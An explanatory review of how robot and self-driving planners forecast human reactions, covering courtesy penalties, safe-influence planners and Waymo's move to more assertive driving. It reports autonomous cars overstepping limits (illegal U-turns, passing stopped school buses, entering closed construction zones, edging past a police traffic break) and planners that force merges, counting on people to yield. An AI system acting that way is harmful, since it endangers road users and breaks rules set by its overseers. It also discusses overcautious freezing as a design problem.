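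*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would lead to a crash. If doing nothing is the default, the car incurs no penalty for spilling coffee inside, because the crash would spill it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but it is hard to define in a way that also works for other tasks. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) warns that recalculating an inactive default at every step may bias the agent towards inaction just when safety requires it to act.

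A poor default causes a different problem for a path-specific objective, because the planner uses the default to predict where people will be. If a car stopped dead on a motorway, the drivers behind would brake. A planner with stopping as its default would score every path as if those drivers were braking, so it could plan to use space behind the car that isn't there.

For a merging car, designers could choose an ordinary, considerate merge as the default. The planner then predicts a 0.98 probability that the driver will open a gap. Edging in scores 7.8, so the car moves again. The planner still has no control incentive over the driver's movements, because it uses the same forecast for every candidate path.

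But it also uses this forecast for a car that forces its way in at speed. Suppose only 70% of drivers would make room in time. The true value of forcing in is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23

while the planner scores it at 7.8, the same as the ordinary merge. If the reward includes even a small bonus for arriving sooner, the planner will prefer to force its way in. It also has no reason to be gentler than the default. A slower approach that raised the chance of yielding to 99.5% would have a true value of 9.45, but the planner would still score it at 7.8.

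*Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* warns that planners can be overcautious or overaggressive when they model people and robots independently, and these errors match that warning. Planners are overcautious when they underestimate cooperation, as with the waiting default, and overaggressive when they overestimate it, as with a forced merge that the planner scores against an ordinary one.

*INTERACT* contains a technique that might limit the second error. It forecasts how other drivers would respond to each of several representative paths, and then refines each path without updating the forecast. During this refinement, it subtracts a penalty proportional to the average distance from the representative path:

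refined score = planning score − λ · average distance

The penalty keeps the car close to the path the forecast was made for. *INTERACT* assumes that drivers respond to a general intention, such as an early lane change, and that small adjustments to the path don't change their response. A path-specific objective could add a similar penalty for departing from an ordinary merge. Forcing in at speed would then be penalized, because at each moment the car would be in a different place than in an ordinary merge.

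*INTERACT* keeps the incentive to influence people, since it compares the refined paths using a separate forecast of people's reactions to each. On simulated driving benchmarks, it reports its largest gains in scenarios that require interaction. This suggests that predicting reactions helps most in the situations where a path-specific objective over movement would prevent it.

The default also depends on whose driving counts as ordinary. If local drivers are pushy, a default merge based on them will make pushy driving the norm for automated cars. Farquhar and colleagues say the estimate of the delicate state shouldn't depend on the agent's current policy, because if it does, the standard guarantees that training will converge no longer apply. A company that keeps updating its default from recordings of its own fleet would break this rule, and the default merge would become more forceful if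 the fleet did.

The planner also needs a prediction of how people would have behaved under the default. The nearest precedent in driving, *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic*, uses hand-written rules to compare a driver's behaviour with and without the automated car. A path-specific objective would need only the prediction of behaviour under the default.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone cannot identify these effects over more than one time step. A simulator can calculate them, but only as accurately as it models drivers. Recorded traffic may also misrepresent the waiting default. Cars that have waited a long time are often those that nobody let in, so recordings of them may understate how often drivers leave room.

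### Whether traffic is stable enough

Removing an agent's incentive to control a delicate state makes the agent safe only if that state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but not if they fumble with it at random. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already deal with influence from many directions. Stability is hard to prove, but a single natural behaviour that leads to a bad outcome disproves it.

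Their own experiment includes an unstable system, a simulated content recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. A path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Preferences drifted even when the recommender chose topics at random. An accurate recommender also tends to show people the same topics repeatedly, which changes their preferences faster whether or not it has an incentive to change them.

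Traffic may be unstable for a similar reason. In the forced merge, the planner chooses the faster path because it wrongly predicts that the driver will yield, not to frighten her or make her brake. Three in ten attempts end in a collision. Waiting can also cause harm, for instance when a car stops at the end of a slip road and the drivers behind have to brake or swerve. The danger probably depends on speed. A clumsy move by a delivery robot at walking pace may only force someone to step aside, while a similar mistake on a motorway could kill people.

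Lindner and colleagues discuss settings where ordinary actions, such as moving, have large effects on the surroundings. In these settings, a strong penalty for changing the world keeps the agent from doing anything, while a weak one allows harmful side effects. A path-specific objective avoids this dilemma because it doesn't penalise change. For the same reason, it doesn't restrain a car that causes harm without benefiting from it.

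Carroll and colleagues offer the most direct published criticism of the method, although they discuss people's preferences and not their movements. They group the method with objectives that judge outcomes by the preferences people would have had if the system had done nothing. Their example is Derek, who dreams of becoming a poet but would hate being one. Without the assistant's encouragement, he would keep the dream but never pursue it. An assistant with such an objective will therefore encourage him to become a poet, which changes his preferences and makes him unhappy.

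Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter objective that forbids the system from changing how people's preferences would naturally develop, and in most of their examples the best policy is then to do nothing. Another version allows influence only if the person would prefer the result under every set of preferences they might come to have, which can also leave inaction as the only option. These examples are small and invented, but they show the same trade-off as the merge. A weak restriction allows harmful side effects, while a strict one can stop the system from acting. Carroll and colleagues don't think designers can avoid the problem by leaving influence out of their models, because most systems that work with people will change people's preferences anyway.

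Nobody appears to have published a test of path-specific objectives on a robot or vehicle. A first test could run the same planner three times in a simulator with drivers who react to the car, once with waiting as the default, once with an ordinary merge as the default, and once with only drivers' lasting expectations protected. Researchers would need to measure collisions, hard braking by other drivers, and the time the car spends waiting, since a planner could improve on any one of these by doing worse on the others.

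## Remedies that keep the forecast of reactions and limit its use

A car can predict that a driver will brake for it and still penalize plans that make her brake. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) argued that cars began to need such a penalty once their planners predicted reactions. A car with a selfish objective didn't bother people much when it assumed its actions wouldn't change theirs, because it stayed out of their way, but it cut them off when it could predict their reactions.

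Sun and colleagues kept the forecast of people's reactions but changed the planner's objective. Other researchers have added other people's interests to the car's reward, or have let a robot influence people only while it has a safe alternative in case they don't comply. All these planners can still edge a car into a lane because they predict that a driver will make room.

### Charging the car for inconvenience

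Sun and colleagues' car minimises the sum of its own cost and a courtesy term:

C_self + λ · max(0, C_H − C_alt)

C_self covers the car's own delay, comfort and risk. C_H is the other driver's cost under the car's plan, and C_alt is the lowest cost she could have achieved if the car had behaved in some alternative way. The weight λ sets how much her inconvenience matters. This planner, like Sadigh and colleagues', assumes that she makes the best response to the car's plan.

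Because of the zero in the formula, the car gains nothing by helping the driver further once she is as well off as she would be under the alternative. Subtracting C_alt alone would not change which plan the car chooses, because C_alt is the same for every plan it considers. Sun and colleagues feared that a car counting all the driver's costs would be too conservative. They also cite psychological findings that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

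They tried three alternatives. The choice matters when, for example, the driver wants to turn right onto a road while the car approaches from her left:

| Alternative behaviour | What she would do | What the courteous car does |
|---|---|---|
| The car isn't there | Turn at once | Slows down and lets her go first |
| The car does whatever helps her most | Turn at once, because the car yields | Slows down and lets her go first |
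| The car carries on as before | Slow down and let it pass | Goes first |

Under the third alternative, she would have had to wait anyway, so the car incurs no penalty for going first.

A path-specific objective uses its default behaviour to predict where people will be, but the courtesy term uses the alternative only to set the size of the penalty. The planner still checks for collisions against its forecast of how the driver will actually react.

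Sun and colleagues simulated a lane change at one-tenth scale, with an autonomous car and a human-driven car both starting at 0.85 metres per second. With no weight on courtesy, the autonomous car left a small gap when it merged in front of the driver, and she had to brake. With a moderate weight, it left a larger gap, so she didn't have to brake hard. With a high weight, it left enough room for her to keep her speed. When both cars started at 0.9 metres per second, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind her. At a left turn, it waited in the middle of the junction until she had passed. Her inconvenience fell as the weight rose, but Sun and colleagues don't report how much time the autonomous car lost.

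Courtesy to one person can also give the car a reason to obstruct another. In one simulation, an obstacle blocked the car's lane while a driver approached from the opposite direction. The courtesy term included only that driver. When its weight was high enough, the car backed up to stop the vehicle behind it from getting in her way. Sun and colleagues concede that this may not be practical on real roads.

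They then tested whether human drivers behave as if they had a courtesy term. They used 100 of 153 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway to estimate what drivers care about, once with the term and once without it. On the other 53, the version with the term produced paths that were closer to the drivers' actual paths and left larger gaps for the drivers behind.

Adding the courtesy term also changed the other weights. Relative to the weight on reaching the new lane, the weight on keeping to the speed limit fell about a hundredfold and the weight on avoiding jerky acceleration rose about as much. Some of the improvement may therefore come from smoother driving. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that even if people are courteous, the courtesy weight that best describes them isn't necessarily the one designers want. They suggest designers might make automated cars more courteous than people,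 particularly when the cars are empty.

### Weighing other people's interests

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It describes how much a person values someone else's reward relative to their own, and expresses this as an angle φ:

g = cos φ · r_self + sin φ · r_other

An egoist has an angle of 0° and counts only their own reward. A person at 45° counts both rewards equally, and a person at 90° counts only the other person's. A competitive person has an angle of −45° and gains when the other loses.

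Dividing the formula by cos φ shows that tan φ has the same role as Sun and colleagues' λ. For an egoist, tan φ is 0. It rises to 1 at 45° and grows without limit as φ approaches 90°. But this formula has no baseline, so it also rewards the car for making the other driver better off.

Schwarting and colleagues mainly use the angle to predict human drivers. Their program estimates it from each driver's movements and updates it during the encounter. They tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges, against a baseline that treated other cars as obstacles keeping to their lanes. The error in predicted position fell by 5% when the program modelled the drivers as egoists who respond to one another. It fell by 18% with the best fixed angle for each driver and by 25% with an angle that changed during the merge. Merging drivers tended to be more competitive than the others.

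In a simulated left turn, the automated car let two egoistic drivers pass and then turned in front of an altruistic one who slowed down. This helps the car avoid freezing, but it delays the most generous driver.

The formula protects people only if designers choose a suitable angle for the car. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a car might become more competitive when it merges, but they give no figures for how the car's angle affects either driver's delay. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) applies the formula to a car that meets pedestrians and restricts the car's angle to between 0° and 90° so that it yields when necessary.

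### When the penalty keeps the car waiting

A large enough weight will keep a car in its lane. In the merging example, suppose the driver loses 3 points if the car edges in sharply and makes her brake. She makes room 98% of the time, so the courtesy term subtracts 0.98 × 3 × λ from the car's score, which becomes

7.8 − 2.94λ

When λ exceeds about 2.3, merging scores less than the 1 point for waiting. The car is then just as stuck as a frozen one, although it hasn't strictly frozen, because its planner rejects the merge as too inconsiderate rather than unsafe.

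Sun and colleagues' simulations couldn't produce this result, because the courteous car had only one driver to wait for. In a continuous stream of traffic, another driver would arrive as soon as the first one left. Schwarting and colleagues point out that a congested junction may never clear.

Designers can tune the weight, and they have some room to do so because the car can also merge more gently. Suppose a gentle merge takes longer, so it is worth 8 points instead of 10, but costs the driver only 0.5 points. With the same 98% chance of a gap, it scores

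0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × (−100) − 0.49λ = 5.84 − 0.49λ

The car now merges sharply when λ is below 0.8, merges gently when λ is between 0.8 and about 9.9, and waits when λ is higher. A much smaller penalty is therefore enough to make the car merge gently than to stop it from merging.

Dense traffic makes the weight λ harder to choose. Suppose each driver who brakes makes the next one brake too, and designers add up everyone's losses. If five drivers each lose as much as the first, the car merges gently only when λ is between about 0.16 and 2, so a weight of 1 still works. If twenty drivers are affected, the upper limit drops to about 0.5, and a weight of 1 keeps the car waiting. No single weight produces a gentle merge in front of both one driver and twenty. Sun and colleagues defined courtesy towards one driver and left open how to extend it to many.

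Designers could instead limit each person's loss, for example by allowing any merge that lowers no one's score by more than 0.5 points. The car could then merge gently however many drivers were behind, but even twenty small losses would not count against the merge. Designers could also lower the value of waiting as time passes, so that the car eventually goes. If the courtesy term included the drivers stuck behind the waiting car, waiting would also be penalized, and giving the term a higher weight might make the car more likely to move.

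*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compares five strategies for making room and finds that courteous vehicles could also benefit from their own behaviour, particularly in heavy traffic. In moderate and heavy traffic, at the same level of courtesy, a strategy labelled Egoism gave better mobility but worse safety than one labelled Altruism. The simulated vehicles followed fixed rules, so these results don't show how human drivers would respond to courteous cars.

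### Influence with a way out

A courtesy term doesn't protect a driver from a car that wrongly expects her to yield. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) addresses this with SLIDE, a planner that lets a robot influence people only while the robot still has a safe action if they respond differently than it predicted.

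The planner treats the encounter as a game in which the robot tries to reach a target and an imaginary opponent, standing in for the person, tries to make it fail. The value of a situation is

V = max{ g, min{ l, min max V⁺ } }

Here g is positive if there is a collision, l is zero or negative if the robot has reached its target, and V⁺ is the value one step later. The robot chooses the action that minimises V⁺, while the opponent chooses the one that maximises it. When V is zero or negative, the robot can reach its target without a collision, whatever the opponent does. (The sign is the reverse of the one in Derajić's formula, where a positive value is safe.)

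SLIDE uses a conditional forecast to limit the opponent's actions, because a robot that guarded against every possible action would be as cautious as any worst-case planner. The forecast contains several possible responses to the robot's plan, each with a probability. The planner discards responses below a minimum probability and guards against the worst action within the range that remains. Since this range depends on the robot's plan, the robot can look for a plan that makes an awkward response unlikely. It also accounts for how its forecast will change as it watches the person.

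Pandya and colleagues tested SLIDE with two simulated arms, one representing a person and the other a robot, that reached for two mugs and two bottles. The simulated person's goal was to reach a different type of object from the robot's, and it switched targets when it detected that both were reaching for the same type. In the following table, a run timed out if the robot reached no object within 15 seconds. The time-out rate is 100% minus the collision and success rates.

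| Planner | Collisions | Reached an object | Timed out | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety control | 28.5% | 71.5% | 0% | 3.5 s |
| Hand-tuned safety rule | 19.1% | 52.3% | 28.6% | 8.9 s |
| Worst-case opponent | 1.4% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 2.6 s |
| Fixed forecast | 1.5% | 98.0% | 0.5% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 0% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was 24% faster than the same kind of planner with a fixed forecast. It had four more collisions in 1,000 runs, which could easily be chance. The robot rarely got stuck with the fixed forecast, probably because it could wait for the person to move or choose another object. A robot has fewer alternatives in a crowded corridor, so these results are weak evidence about dense surroundings.

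Some of the time saved may have come from sharper forecasts in general. Compared with the fixed forecast, the conditional forecast narrowed the range of actions the robot had to guard against by more than a third on average, but by only about 5 to 8% when the simulated person was changing targets.

SLIDE's safety limit worked well against a simulated person who never changed targets, with collisions in 1.8% of runs. In one example, the robot tried for a few steps to make the person switch targets, then reached for a different one itself. Collisions rose to 3.8% against a simulated person who always went for the robot's apparent target. SLIDE learned an approximate solution to the game, so it can't guarantee safety even against the responses it allows for.

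Pandya and colleagues didn't measure what people lost through the robot's influence. Their planner has no penalty for making someone give up a bottle for a mug to make way for the robot. On the road, a safety limit alone would let a self-driving car cut in front of every cautious driver, provided it could always pull back. Designers could add a courtesy term to limit what people lose when they give way, since the safety limit only covers the danger if they don't.

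A safety limit can also keep a robot waiting. As designers lower the minimum probability for a response, the planner guards against more responses and gets closer to the worst-case version. A car that changes lanes at speed may also need a long stretch of free road to recover, which it won't have in dense traffic.

### Crowd planners and people who don't cooperate

SICNav plans a robot's motion through a crowd and predicts the crowd's behaviour in a single optimisation (described in Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *CARE*). Later work in this line predicts the crowd with diffusion models, neural networks that generate possible futures. Planning the two together lets a robot anticipate that people will make room, but it doesn't by itself limit how much room the robot takes.

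Liu and colleagues' own planner, CARE, does consider the person's progress. It controls a robot that carries a load while a person leads the way. The person may walk through a gap that is too narrow for the robot, then slow down or wait while it finds a way round. CARE forecasts the person's response to each movement the robot could make. It changes the robot's initial plan only if it predicts that an alternative would let the person move more steadily, keep the two better coordinated and suit the space around the robot.

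The forecast must also be based on what the robot will actually do. A safety filter may slow or redirect a command after the planner has chosen it, and the person will respond to the altered movement. CARE therefore applies its constraints before forecasting the response. Similarly, if a courteous car's safety filter turned a smooth merge into a hesitant one, the planner would have calculated the driver's inconvenience for the smooth merge.

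CARE also has a remedy for getting stuck. If the robot makes too little progress for too long, the program starts its search from a bolder movement but still scores the alternatives in the same way. CARE had the highest success rate in tests where the person could continue but the robot had to detour, and it moved the robot more smoothly than two standard planners that don't forecast a separate response to each movement. However, a person leading a robot wants it to keep up, while a passer-by has no such interest in its progress.

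The joint model limits the robot in another way, because the robot is expected to give way along with everyone else. This only shares the effort fairly if people do their part, which they often didn't in Stratton and colleagues' block-building experiment. CoHAN, which assumes equal cooperation, had worse effects on people than the researchers had expected. People took less direct paths around it than around any other version of the robot. They also felt more discomfort than with the versions that predicted people would stand still or keep their velocity. This may be partly because CoHAN updated its forecasts only 8 times a second, while those simpler versions updated theirs 50 times a second.

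The neural network, also a joint model, had learned from pedestrians who don't always cooperate equally. People moved more smoothly around the robot that used it than around the robots with the two simpler forecasts, and the team was about as productive. A robot with a joint model may therefore be both considerate and useful if the model learns how much people really cooperate.

### Measuring the robot's progress and the human cost together

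Studies of influence-aware planners usually report how well the robot performed. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) found that most tests of such controllers for cars measure speed, safety margins or computing time, often without any human drivers. Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 study did include people, but it had only eight participants, who saw the road from above, and its systematic results covered little more than whether those participants yielded.

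Scarì and colleagues propose that researchers also measure how safe drivers feel, how they judge the other car and how hard they have to work. They measured all three, along with merging success, in a driving simulator study that compared merges involving the 2016 planner with merges between two human drivers. They report critical differences in the drivers' experience. But the study compared an automated car with a human-driven one, so it doesn't show what a stricter limit on the automated car's influence would change.

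*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) measures the comfort of drivers on the main road by the jerk they experience, and delay by the speed of a vehicle further back. It reports that its planner achieved better comfort, safety and traffic flow than three others in 100 tests. The planners differed in more than their consideration for other drivers, so the gains can't be attributed to that consideration alone.

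No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have kept the forecast constant, varied the limit on the planner's influence, and measured both the robot's progress and the burden on people. The older test by Bansal and colleagues comes closer, because it varied the selfishness factor and timed the merges of both cars. But merge times don't fully measure the burden on people, since a driver can merge quickly and still have to brake hard or feel threatened.

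Stratton and colleagues measured how both the robot and real people fared, though they varied the forecast of people's reactions and not the limit on its use. At both sites, people walked faster when the robot took less direct paths. In Toulouse, people took less direct paths when the robot moved faster, and they felt more discomfort when it moved faster and more directly. This suggests that when a robot makes better progress in a small room, people are often worse off. However, these are only correlations, and the influence could run the other way, since someone hurrying across the room may have forced the robot to take a longer path.

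## What robotaxis and delivery robots do in traffic and crowds

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had to choose between cars that hold up traffic and cars that push in. For years it favored caution. During 2025 its cars began driving noticeably more assertively, and Waymo's managers explained why.

### Why Waymo made its cars bolder

Waymo's cars used to let other drivers go first at stop signs in San Francisco, according to *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report. One passenger avoided taking them downtown after being stuck in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San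 Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that overly passive cars become disruptive.

His colleague David Margines had given another reason six months earlier, arguing that an assertive driver is more predictable because it does what people expect of other drivers. According to SFist (2025), he also said the cars' more humanlike behaviours had made them safer, though SFist had not seen the data behind this.

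Both managers appealed to the interests of other road users, which is reasonable because a hesitant car delays the people behind it and is hard for others to predict. But bolder driving also gets Waymo's passengers to their destinations sooner, so a planner that considered only its own car's progress would drive that way too. The managers' statements don't show how much weight the software gives to people outside the car.

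William Riggs, an engineering professor who rode in the cars, found that they had become more anticipatory and assertive. They would start rolling at a crosswalk once a pedestrian had nearly crossed. Bindley saw or heard of cars that changed lanes without signalling, passed obstacles more closely than a human driver would, and set off from a four-way stop at the same time as the car next to them instead of waiting their turn. In San Bruno, police pulled over a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them.

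Most of these manoeuvres don't depend on anyone making room. A car that sets off behind a pedestrian uses space she has already left. Ludwick gives the example of a car stuck behind a delivery truck. The car may now cross a double yellow line to get round the truck, as a human driver would. A traffic rule had probably kept such cars waiting, so predicting people's reactions better would not have helped them.

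A columnist for the Los Angeles Times described something closer to the invented merge. During a rush hour in 2026, her Waymo had to turn left onto a bumper-to-bumper street in Venice Beach. It nudged its way in before it had a clear gap, while other drivers gave it nasty looks. This was a single ride, and we can't tell from the looks whether anyone had to brake hard.

Police can't do much about this kind of pushiness. When Bindley wrote, they could not cite a car without a driver. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* describes rules, due to take effect on 1 July 2026, that let police send the operator a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. The rules don't help a driver who has to brake because a robotaxi has lawfully squeezed in front of her.

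### What the nudging reveals about the planner

The merging example is some evidence, though not proof, that a car that nudges must be forecasting how people will react. Even with no penalty for a collision, the planner with the fixed forecast would have scored edging in at 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, against 1 for waiting, so lowering the penalty would not have made it move.

A real car could still nudge without a conditional forecast if its reward favoured small advances that are safe in themselves, or if it had learned from recordings of human drivers who nudge. Waymo doesn't publish the planner that runs in its cars, so outsiders can't tell which design it uses. They also can't tell whether the planner includes anything like a courtesy term, or whether Waymo has tried to remove any incentive to influence people. A small courtesy term might not change a car's behaviour on most trips.

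Even less is known about other operators. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* mentions tests in which Tesla's software exceeded speed limits and passed cyclists illegally, but it gives no details, and breaking a speed limit is different from relying on people to yield. There appears to be no public account of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, or the firms that run delivery robots on pavements deliberately changing how their vehicles drive in the way Waymo did.

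### Which stoppages come from a missing gap

A robotaxi stopped in the road looks frozen, but many unrelated problems can cause the stop. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that robotaxis generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure what to do. A stop is evidence about the effect of ignoring people's reactions only if the car was waiting for room that people would have made had it moved.

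The most disruptive case began on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymos stopped at dark junctions and in traffic lanes. Waymo recorded nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it is probably counting the same stoppages, and one car can stop several times. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car by hand. Stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

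Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the delays to a backlog of confirmation requests. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day and sent so many requests at once that the answers came late. City dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency personnel once waited 53 minutes on hold.

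Koopman called this an "operational management failure" and not, as far as he could see, a failure of the cars' software. Either way, the blackout is weak evidence about the freezing that Trautman and Krause explained, because a car waiting for an answer from a remote worker would wait at an empty junction too. Waymo can now tell the whole fleet about an outage, so that cars don't have to ask for help at each dark traffic light, and this remedy also has nothing to do with other drivers' reactions.

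Some of the 1,600 stoppages may have had other causes. When traffic lights are out, drivers have to work out among themselves who goes first, and in heavy traffic a car that waits for a clear opening could be stuck for a long time. Waymo hasn't released the figures that would show how often this happened. At the city's hearing in March 2026, it declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it employed relative to the size of its fleet. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company also withheld information from state regulators in January.

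During the blackout, robotaxis also got in one another's way. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent. The cars and their remote helpers can't fix this by predicting human drivers better.

Videos of other standoffs have circulated widely, and most of them are weak evidence of freezing:

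- On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* reports that two of them appeared to have hit each other and that the third stopped when it sensed them.
- In Atlanta, three Waymos sat side by side at a broken traffic light that was flashing red, according to the Miami Herald. The signal is the obvious suspect, though a car at a flashing red light must also find a gap before it goes.
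- In May 2026, a driver filmed herself behind two Waymos that stayed put through ten green lights, as Motor1 reported. A car with a green light doesn't normally need anyone to make room for it, so a missing gap is an unlikely explanation.
- On 4 July 2026, Waymos stood in San Francisco traffic because their batteries had run down, the cause given in BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*.
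- In Miami Beach, two Waymos faced each other at a junction without moving. The video described by the Miami New Times lasts 21 seconds and doesn't establish why.

A Waymo on a bridge over the Venice canals in Los Angeles behaved more like the textbook freezing robot. According to a witness quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Paralyzed By Venice Canal Parade* (2025), it moved forward, backed away and tried again, blocking the bridge for at least 45 minutes. A parade of small boats was passing underneath, and the article's author guesses that the car mistook them for obstacles on the road. If so, a model of how people make room wouldn't have prevented the freeze, because the boats were never in the car's way.

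A San Francisco video from November 2024 is the best candidate for a case of robots freezing because they ignore how others will react to them. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* describes two Waymos stuck behind a parked delivery van. A third Waymo, which had been trying to pass the van from the other direction, stood facing them with a fourth behind it. One side had to back up or squeeze over to let the other through, but neither did.

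Fixed forecasts could produce this deadlock. If each car predicts that the other will stay where it is, both find the road blocked and wait, which makes both predictions come true. Replanning doesn't help, because every new observation shows a stationary car. Two human drivers usually get out of this when one edges forward or reverses and the other responds. The standoff fits Trautman and Krause's explanation but doesn't confirm it, because it would look the same on video if the cars were following a rule against reversing or waiting for remote help.

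### Cars that went when they should have waited

A Waymo had the opposite problem in November 2026, when the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on a freeway near San Francisco. In a traffic break, officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the cars behind them, in this case so that workers could clear debris. Potter writes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, then gave up when an officer swerved into the opening to block it. Other accounts describe the car as bolder. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that it tried to "blow right by".

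In ordinary traffic, an assertive car edges towards a doubtful gap and drivers often let it in, but these officers were there to keep everyone out. Hogan attributes the incident to the software's difficulty with unfamiliar situations. That seems a likelier cause than the car's assertiveness, because a car that understood the blockade would have stayed back however assertive its settings.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited this incident, and another in which three Waymos entered a closed construction zone, when it barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway service in its other markets. The cars could still use surface streets. On 20 November, the company recalled its robotaxis over problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand.

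Earlier recalls also dealt with cars that kept going when they should have stopped. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists one in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses and another in June 2026 for entering closed ramps and construction zones. These recalls came after observers had noticed the bolder driving, but none of the reports gives it as the cause. Even a car that drives cautiously may enter a closed lane if it fails to recognise the closure.

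### What the crash figures measure

The most careful independent comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. It covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people fail to report about half of all crashes. To make the two records comparable, the researchers read the companies' reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

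Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. At the human rate, they would have had about 200. The following table shows rates per million miles, and the last column is Waymo's rate divided by the human rate. The rear-end figures cover crashes between two vehicles.

| Crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
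| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Struck from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Struck side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |

The rear-end figures bear most directly on excessive caution, because drivers behind a car that brakes for no visible reason may run into it. Per mile, other drivers ran into Waymo's cars from behind less often than into human-driven cars, or at worst about equally often, given the width of the interval, so there is no sign that the cautious cars of those years attracted many rear-end collisions. The Waymo was the car in front in 13 of the 15 rear-end crashes, mainly because Waymo's cars hardly ever hit anyone from behind. For human drivers the share is half by definition, since every such crash has one car in front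 and one behind.

Of the 64 cars, 28 were stationary just before the crash. The figures don't distinguish stops at red lights from needless stops in a lane, so they can't show how many crashes freezing caused.

The comparison has other limits. The researchers had to judge which crashes people would have reported. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo's cars and the human drivers were driving in different conditions. About half of the Waymos that crashed had nobody inside, which lowers the number of people who could be hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can do better than that average and still drive worse than an attentive person.

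Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Ludwick gave San Francisco's busy streets as the reason for assertive driving, and dense traffic might explain the smaller difference there. But the human crash rate in San Francisco was also about half the rate in Phoenix, and police forces record crashes differently.

The biggest limitation for judging assertiveness is that the data end in December 2024, months before the first reports of bolder driving, so the rate of 1.28 mostly reflects the earlier, more polite driving. Newer figures come from the company itself. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026), a Waymo researcher puts the rate of serious-injury crashes at 95% below that of human drivers, over 271 million miles up to June 2026. Bindley had reported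 91% in December 2025, when the company spoke of 100 million miles. Most of the 271 million miles were therefore probably driven after the change in driving style, and serious crashes have not obviously become more common.

*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the number per million miles was falling.

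A falling crash rate doesn't show that assertiveness is safe, because Waymo changed many other things over the same period. Suppose nudging into traffic added 0.1 crashes per million miles while better recognition of cyclists and parked cars removed 0.3. The total would fall from 1.28 to 1.08, and the nudging would look harmless or even helpful.

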